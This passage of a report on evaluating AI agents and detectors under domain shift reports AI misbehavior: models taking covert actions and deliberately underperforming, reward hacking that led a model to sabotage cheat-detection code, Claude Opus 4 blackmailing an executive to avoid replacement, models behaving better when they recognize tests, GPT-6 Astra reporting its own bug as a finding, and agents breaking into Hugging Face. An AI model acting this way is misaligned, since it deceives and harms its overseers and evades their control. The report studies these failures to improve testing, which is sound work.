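DistilBERT missed more than half of the attacks in text about code. In legal text it caught nearly all of them but also flagged a quarter of the harmless text. That false-alarm rate varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20 points across five training runs. Averaging results across the fields would combine missed attacks, which are a security failure, with false alarms, which are a nuisance to users.

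Shire and Kim changed the format of prompts by wrapping them in JSON (a common format for exchanging data between programs), burying them in other text, or putting an official-looking instruction in front of them. The detectors then flagged about 80% of the harmless prompts, compared with 1% to 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. This difference overstates the effect of format, because the reformatted prompts came from a difficult collection of harmless text about security and AI instructions, which the detectors often flagged even in its original format.

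| Detector | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Difficult ones, original format | Difficult ones, new format | Increase with the new format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 5.1% | 40.9% | 79.2% | 38 points |
| DistilBERT | 2.5% | 47.0% | 78.3% | 31 points |
| DeBERTa | 1.2% | 38.3% | 81.1% | 43 points |

About half the apparent effect therefore comes from the choice of prompts. The remaining 31 to 43 points are still far more than most changes of subject produced. This estimate is rough because the researchers reformatted only 333 of the 1,472 difficult prompts, and those may have been harder or easier than the rest. The official-looking prefix could also turn some borderline prompts into real attacks, and flagging those would be correct.

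The guardrail's gap may have been small because Wen and colleagues converted every log to one format, even though they changed the subject of the websites. When Shire and Kim changed the format but kept the underlying text, their detectors failed on a large scale. The tasks and models are too different for a direct comparison, but a test that standardizes its inputs can't measure sensitivity to format.

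Shire and Kim also tried to reduce false alarms by adding 419 difficult harmless prompts to the training data. On similar prompts that they had written themselves, DeBERTa's false alarm rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1%. On prompts from public collections, it fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. A team that tested only on its own prompts would have thought the problem was solved. As in Fomin's tests on held-out datasets, the source of the examples has to be treated as part of the domain, along with their subject and format.

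### Choosing what to hold out

The procedure below is inferred from the results of these studies, none of which tested it. It treats a software system as a combination of features and holds out chosen features, rather than whole systems that may not differ in the relevant ways.

1. List the structural features that could change what the system sees, what it can do or what counts as success. For the refund agent, these include the database design, the tools and the permission rules. The features that Zimmermann and his colleagues recorded for each software project are a useful model.
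2. Write down the values of each feature in the training data and the values expected in use. Database design, for example, might be a table of orders or a ledger.
3. Define success separately for each system, and check that an expert who follows that system's rules would pass.
4. Group systems that share code, templates, vendors or authors, and keep each group on one side of the split.
5. Hold out some values completely. Also hold out some combinations whose separate values all appear in training.
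6. Report the score at each level of novelty, with the number of systems behind it, and use the same agent software and budget throughout.

Suppose a team can build test systems with four database designs, three sets of tools and two permission rules, which gives 24 combinations. It could hold out all six combinations that use one of the database designs. It could also hold out three of the remaining 18, chosen so that every remaining design, toolset and rule still appears in training. That leaves 15 combinations for training and gives four levels to report.

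| Level | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New task | Only the request | Another refund at company A |
| New system | The company and its data | A different company with A's tables, tools and rules |
| New combination | A pairing of familiar features | Company C, with A's tables and B's approval rule |
| New value | A feature absent from training | A ledger, when every training system had a table of orders |

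If scores drop between the first two levels, the agent probably depends on details of particular companies. A drop at the third level suggests that it has learned to treat one feature as a sign of another. A drop at the fourth may mean that it lacks a skill the new design requires. These interpretations are reliable only if the tasks are equally hard at every level, and using separate companies doesn't guarantee that.

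The team can control for difficulty by storing one company's purchases both as orders and as a ledger, then giving the agent the same requests in each form. This is the principle behind Shire and Kim's reformatted prompts, and it works even for a commercial model that the team can't retrain. The team should still build several companies in each form, because one company's ledger may be unusually confusing. The result will apply only to the designs tested, so a company with any other design will need its own test.

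## Testing agents in unseen tasks and settings

A company choosing an agent to process refunds will probably start with the one that scored highest on published tasks. It is then assuming that the agents that do best on those tasks will also do best on its own tasks, and that an agent that pursued the right goal and followed the rules in tests will do the same in a new setting. Researchers have found cases where each assumption failed, including some where the agent's skills carried over well.

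### A competition with hidden equipment

A 2025 competition for agents that help maintain industrial equipment provided one of the few direct tests of whether rankings carry over. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) report in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* that 149 teams registered. (Dhaval Patel of IBM, who led this work, is not the Patel who reviewed Epic's models.) The tasks came from *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark of jobs such as diagnosing a fault in a chiller or writing a work order.

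Every agent used the same language model, Llama 3 70B. In the planning track, teams could change only the instructions for turning a request into a plan. In the execution track, they could change only the code that carries out the plan. The organizers scored entries on 11 public tasks, then ran each team's best public entry on 11 hidden tasks about types of equipment that the public tasks did not cover.

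| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams tested on the hidden tasks | 20 | 13 |
| Mean public score | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Mean hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Rank correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |

The ranking of the teams mostly held in planning, even though scores fell by 11.3 points. It did not hold at all in execution, where the average score barely changed, so a small generalization gap is not evidence that the best agent will stay the best.

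The new equipment may not have caused the entire drop in planning scores. Teams could submit up to 50 times, and the organizers kept each team's best public score, which favors lucky entries. The hidden tasks may also have been harder.

Thirteen teams are too few to support Patel and colleagues' conclusion that public execution scores contain no information about hidden performance. A later paper by some of the same researchers gives a 95% interval of about −0.64 to 0.45 for the correlation and calls the result only suggestive.

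The tests were also very short. With 11 tasks, each one is worth about nine points, and the score of an agent with a true success rate of 54% has a standard error of about 15 points. Noise of this size lowers the correlation between two tests even if the agents' true order is the same in both. Roughly,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests, meaning the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between agents. Suppose the teams' true success rates had a standard deviation of 10 points. Each test's reliability would be 10²/(10² + 15²), or 0.31, so a perfectly preserved order would produce an observed correlation of only about 0.31. That is inside the interval for the execution track. The real noise was probably smaller, because all the teams faced the same tasks and a hard task lowers everyone's score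 together. The planning tests were just as short and still reached 0.69.

The organizers gave public tasks twice the weight of hidden ones in the final standings. The winning team, Smart Maintenance Crew, solved eight public execution tasks but only five hidden ones. BlueCube, which finished fourth, solved five public tasks and seven hidden ones. The official execution scores were 57.3 for Smart Maintenance Crew and 46.4 for BlueCube. If the organizers had swapped the two weights, BlueCube would have led by about 52 to 49. Competition organizers who want to reward agents that work on new equipment should base the ranking mainly on the hidden tasks.

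### Ranking agents by how well their scores transfer

In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) propose a different basis for rankings. They define *predictive validity* as the correlation between agents' ranks on the tasks used to compare them and their ranks on tasks outside that set. They would measure it at three levels of shift:

- *Held-out scenarios* (mild): split one benchmark at random, keeping the same mix of tasks in both parts.
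- *Cross-subset transfer* (moderate): rank agents on every type of equipment except one, test them on that one, and repeat for each type. This is leave-one-domain-out applied to rankings.
- *Adversarial perturbation* (strong): keep the task but rephrase the request, rename the machines, restate the dates or add irrelevant details.

A correlation describes a group of agents, so it cannot rank one agent against another. For that, the paper suggests giving each agent *c* a score,

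PV(c) = α·M(c) − β·S(c) − γ·Q(c).

M is the agent's mean score on the usual tasks, S is the standard deviation of its rank across the three kinds of unseen task, and Q is the interquartile range of its scores on individual tasks. The paper doesn't set values for the weights α, β and γ. One drawback is that S penalizes an agent whose rank improves in new settings as much as one whose rank worsens.

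The researchers name four results they would need before considering their position well supported, and they promise to publish that the position was refuted if a controlled experiment doesn't produce those results.

| What to measure | Result needed |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation between usual and unseen tasks | Below 0.85 for at least two of the three levels |
| Whether the top three agents drop out of the top five on unseen tasks | In at least 10% of splits |
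| Correlation between an agent's mean score and its variability on unseen tasks | Above 0.2 |
| Overlap between the top ten by PV and the top ten by mean score | Below 0.85 |

Stating these thresholds in advance is good practice, but some are easy to meet. The overlap is the number of agents on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lists share nine agents out of ten, the overlap is 9/11, or 0.82, so replacing a single agent is enough to meet the threshold. Noise alone can also push a correlation below 0.85. By the formula above, if true success rates vary by 10 points, each test would need about 140 tasks for a perfectly preserved order to give an observed correlation of 0.85. The public benchmark has 141 tasks.

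The mild level offers a way to correct for this. A random split involves no shift, so the correlation between its two halves shows how much agreement to expect from tests of that length, and no fixed threshold is needed. If that correlation is 0.60, a correlation of 0.55 across types of equipment means the new equipment has hardly changed the order, while 0.10 means it has changed the order a lot.

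Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not run the controlled experiment. Their evidence comes mostly from the competition and from 14 unpublished studies that extend the same benchmark. One of these, PHMForge, has 99 tasks about eight types of equipment. The pass rate was 84.1% on tasks about bearings and 42.7% on tasks about motors. Motor tasks may be harder, so the 41-point difference does not measure failed transfer. Replacing precise requests with the vaguer wording that machine operators use lowered the pass rate from 80.6% to 48.6%. That comparison is more informative because the tasks stayed the same, although vague wording may also leave out information an agent needs.

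### Rankings across different benchmarks

A broader comparison uses Exgentic, a framework that Bandel and colleagues built in 2026 to run the same agents on six benchmarks. According to *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026), it combines five agent designs with five language models, none customized for a particular benchmark. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues report rank correlations between benchmarks ranging from 0.32 to 0.85. The best agents were therefore largely the same on some pairs of benchmarks, but on other pairs an agent's rank on one benchmark was a weak predictor of its rank on the other.

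Bandel and colleagues interpret the low correlations between benchmarks as evidence that current designs suit particular kinds of tasks instead of generalizing robustly. Correlations can also be low because two benchmarks require different skills. A person who is excellent at answering customers may be mediocre at programming, and this wouldn't be a failure to generalize. Either way, a ranking from unlike tasks is a poor guide for a company choosing an agent.

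*AgentHop* (2026), a benchmark that requires agents to combine evidence from several scientific papers, shows the same pattern. Its ranking of models agreed closely with rankings from several tests of knowledge, reasoning and tool use, but less closely with those from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro (correlation 0.46, 12 models) and the web search benchmark BrowseComp (0.38, 10 models). With so few models, the true correlation in either case could be near zero or fairly strong.

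The software around a model can also change how models rank. In ShellBench, a test of everyday tasks involving email, calendars and receipts, GPT-6 Astra did better than Claude Fable 5.2 when both ran in an environment called Pi, but worse in Claude Code. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. Anthropic makes both Claude Code and Fable, so Fable may have trained in that environment, which would then be unfamiliar only to its competitors.

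In the Exgentic study, the choice of language model explained more of the differences in scores than the design of the agent around it. But a small design change can still help in several settings. Rodionov ran one agent, without customizing it, on ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, mazes and command-line tasks. He then added an instruction to stop and report any difficulty, after which a simple program prompted the agent to continue. Scores rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points on ARC-AGI-3. They also rose in seven of eight comparisons on the mazes, but results on command-line tasks were mixed. The agent also used more computation, which may account for part of the gain.

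An agent with controls designed for ARC-AGI-3 still did better there than the general agent. One of those controls restarts a game when it is over. The general agent's instructions already included this rule, but moving the decision into a script closed roughly 34% to 60% of the gap. This suggests that an agent may score low in a new setting because it doesn't reliably use information it already has.

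### One organization's own work

An organization can avoid the problem of benchmarks that don't resemble its work by testing agents on that work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, did this twice in late 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. It had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each of the six models had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task without human help.

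Epoch's staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't mean AI can do 65% of the work. If an employee had submitted any of those results, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for revisions. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length so low that 22% of the runs in its experiment produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

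In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer versions of both leaders. Again, none met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, even though the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

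Other comparisons put GPT-6.2 Astra ahead. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI figures in which Astra led Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. The comparison was uneven because Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) also ranks Astra first on 206 tasks from 14 specialist partners, but describes it as bad at software engineering.

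If the 17-point difference isn't noise, Epoch's results are enough to reject the claim that models with equal benchmark scores will do equally well in every workplace. But they aren't enough to estimate how often such differences occur or how large they usually are. That would require results from many organizations, not just more tasks from Epoch.

Epoch removed a simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping tasks once models can do them helps track what remains difficult, but it means that the models' failure on every remaining task can't be used to estimate how much of Epoch's work they can do.

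The Remote Labor Index draws on many more sources, with 240 paid projects from 358 freelancers in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of the model that Epoch tested, produced work at least as good as a professional's on 16.1% of projects. The index is a better basis for claims about freelance work in general, but a freelance project usually comes with a complete brief, while much of an employee's work depends on knowing how the organization does things.

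The index also tested whether AI judges could replace human ones. The AI judges ranked the models correctly but gave GPT-5.5 almost three times its true score. A company could perhaps use an AI judge to choose between agents, but not to decide whether the best one is good enough.

Epoch's method is the easiest part of its work for other organizations to reuse. They can collect tasks their employees have already done, give the agent what a new employee would receive, and have the people who normally check such work grade the results.

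### Capable agents with the wrong goal

The tests above measure whether an agent succeeds, but an agent can also fail in a new setting by competently doing something nobody wanted. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from left to right, jumping over pits and avoiding enemies, until it reaches a coin. The researchers trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and gradually favors those that lead to reward. They rewarded it only for touching the coin.

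In every training level, the coin was at the far right. The agent learned to play well, including on new levels of the same kind. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still jumped over the pits and dodged the enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in the new domain but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The cause resembles that of a shortcut in a chest X-ray model. During training, going to the coin and going to the end of the level earned the same reward, so nothing favored one goal over the other. A test on a random sample of new levels generated the same way couldn't have distinguished the two goals, no matter how many levels it included.

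An ordinary out-of-domain score would have fallen when the coin moved, without showing why. Suppose two agents each collect the coin in 40% of the altered levels, but one reaches the end of 95% of levels while the other usually falls into a pit. Despite their equal scores, more practice at jumping would help only the agent that falls. To tell these failures apart, evaluators need to record how well an agent moves through the level as well as whether it collects the coin.

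When the researchers put the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. A few examples can therefore have a large effect if they distinguish the intended goal from the alternative, but it is hard to know which alternative to rule out. In another of their games, an agent earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers made keys more common than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use.

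These experiments show how an agent behaves, but any goal attributed to it is an interpretation. The CoinRun agent may be trying to reach the final wall, or it may just have learned to move right. The researchers made the levels ambiguous on purpose, so the results can't be used to estimate how often such ambiguity arises by accident. It could arise if, for example, every customer in an agent's training data who asked for a refund was entitled to one. The agent could then learn to grant refunds on request instead of checking whether each is due.

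### Safety training in settings it did not cover

Developers train language models to follow rules as well as to complete tasks, so they need to know whether the models still follow those rules in settings the training did not include. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, studied this with OpenAI. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read principles against deception and reason about them before acting. They then measured how often the models took *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

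The evaluation was a large domain shift test, with more than 180 environments across 26 sets of tasks that differed substantially from the training tasks. The average rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. This is strong evidence that the training's effect extended well beyond the situations it covered.

An average rate of about 0.4% across 26 sets could come from a rate of 10% in one set and zero in the other 25. The researchers found serious misbehavior that survived the training, and further adversarial testing produced more.

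*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., Anthropic, November 2025) describes a case where safety training failed to carry over. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test program report success without solving the problem, and then trained it on real tasks where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained, such as cooperating with malicious users. When asked to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts.

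The researchers next applied standard safety training, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. The model then behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. A developer who tested it only with chat prompts would have concluded that the training had worked.

Agentic tasks differ from chats in the actions available to the model. A model in a chat can refuse a harmful request, but it can't quietly weaken a piece of code. More varied safety training reduced the problem. So did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, which apparently kept it from associating cheating with misconduct in general. Once the safety training includes agentic tasks, however, those tasks are no longer held out, so developers need a different kind of setting to test whether the improvement generalizes.

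Anthropic's study shows that safety training can fail in this way. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers deliberately supplied the information about cheating and chose tasks vulnerable to it.

Later work suggests that tests of safe conduct don't necessarily agree with one another either. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for agents, found that three of them ranked the same 18 models differently. In R-Judge, a model decides whether another agent's recorded actions were safe. AgentHarm measures whether an agent will carry out harmful requests. A model could rank near the top on AgentHarm but near the bottom at recognizing safe records as safe in R-Judge.

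Some apparent safety differences also reflect general ability. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy on R-Judge correlated at 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. A newer model could therefore score higher on safety because it knows more, even if it acts no differently.

The audit also shows how unreliable correlations from small samples can be. The correlation between the R-Judge and AgentHarm measures was −0.64 with seven models, which seemed to show a trade-off, but 0.02 with 18 models. The first figure had a rough 95% interval of about −0.94 to 0.22, so it was never clearly different from zero. The competition's execution result, based on 13 teams, could change just as much with more teams.

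Even within one task, success and safety need separate scores. UA.News reports that in ShellBench, about 10% of attempts with a broadly correct result broke at least one safety requirement. In a task involving records of a laptop handover, agents failed to notice and hide a confidential access token in 18.6% of attempts. A test that checked only the finished work would have counted many such attempts as successes.

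### When a model recognizes the test

During a safety test, a language model may infer from the prompt that it is being tested, which a hospital's pneumonia model can't do. If the language model then behaves differently, the test and real use are separate domains, even if the tasks are otherwise identical.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues tested whether models could tell evaluations from real use, much as the experiments on site-specific cues in chest X-rays first checked whether a model could identify the hospital. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both sources and asked models to classify them. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both did better on agentic tasks than on chats. This shows that models at the time could often recognize a test when asked,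 but not that they did so unprompted or that it affected their behavior.

*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a scenario in which a model at a fictional company learns that it is about to be replaced and finds information it could use to blackmail the executive responsible. In one experiment, researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before acting. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. The model's conclusion may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers did not control which conclusion it reached. In runs where the model was already inclined toward blackmail, it might also have been more inclined to treat the scenario as real.

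Schoen and colleagues addressed this in the Apollo study by altering the models' written reasoning. Making a model more aware that it was being tested reduced covert actions, and making it less aware increased them. This is stronger evidence for the same reason that changing the pneumonia rates was stronger evidence than showing that a network could identify the hospital. The anti-scheming training also made the models mention being tested more often, so the researchers couldn't rule out that better recognition of tests caused part of the fall in covert actions from 13% to 0.4%.

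A made-up example shows how this could happen. Let *q* be the share of test cases that a model recognizes. Suppose it misbehaves at a rate t in cases that it recognizes as tests and at a rate u in those that it takes to be real. If both sorts of case are equally tempting, the measured rate is

m = q·t + (1 − q)·u.

With t = 0.5%, u = 5% and q = 80%, the measured rate is 1.4%. If further training raises q to 95% without changing t or u, the measured rate falls to about 0.7%, and the model appears twice as safe. But it still misbehaves 5% of the time in real use, assuming it never mistakes a user for a test.

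Adding more tests doesn't stop a model from recognizing them if they all share the same telltale features. An evaluator could count only the cases where the model's reasoning doesn't mention a test, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Making tests more realistic should help, as long as the evaluator checks whether models can still distinguish the tests from real use.

### What evidence from real use adds

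Records of real use avoid part of this problem, because users aren't running a test. They also include situations no evaluator thought to design. The ShellBench benchmark draws on more than 10 million anonymized interactions with agents. Its tasks are still artificial, but their content is more likely to resemble what people ask agents to do.

Developers can also base tests on real incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then designed a new evaluation based on the incident, which it describes in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of that model. Such a test covers a failure known to be possible, but it is less useful for predicting unfamiliar failures. A later model may also recognize the incident from news reports in its training data.

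User complaints can also point to problems that benchmarks miss. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that many users found GPT-6.2 Astra excellent at hard problems but poor at understanding what they wanted. This would fit a model whose abilities carry over to new settings better than its grasp of the user's goal does. People who post about a model are not a random sample of its users, so their complaints are useful for deciding what to test but can't establish how common the problems are.

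Measuring how often something happens requires a large sample. If a developer checks *n* randomly chosen conversations and finds no case of a behavior, the rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 30,000 conversations with no cases, the rate could still be about 1 in 10,000, or 100 cases a day for an agent that handles a million conversations daily.

This calculation also assumes that the developer notices every case. If a monitoring system catches only a quarter of them, the upper limit is four times as high. The share it catches is hard to measure when an agent hides its conduct, because well-hidden cases leave no obvious failure to count. Developers can estimate this share by planting known examples in the records, though real cases may be harder to spot than planted ones.

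Silent trials like those at hospitals work less well for agents because their actions change what happens next. If an agent proposes a refund and the company doesn't issue it, nobody learns how the agent would have handled the customer's reply. Replaying past conversations, as OpenAI did to predict the behavior of GPT-5.4, has a similar limit because the developer has to simulate the tools.

A company can get closer to real use by letting an agent act on a small number of low-value cases, with a person approving each action. The company would see how the agent handles its own database and rules, and could stop the trial before much harm was done. But the agent can see that its actions need approval, so if the company later removes that step, the agent will be working under conditions that the trial did not cover.
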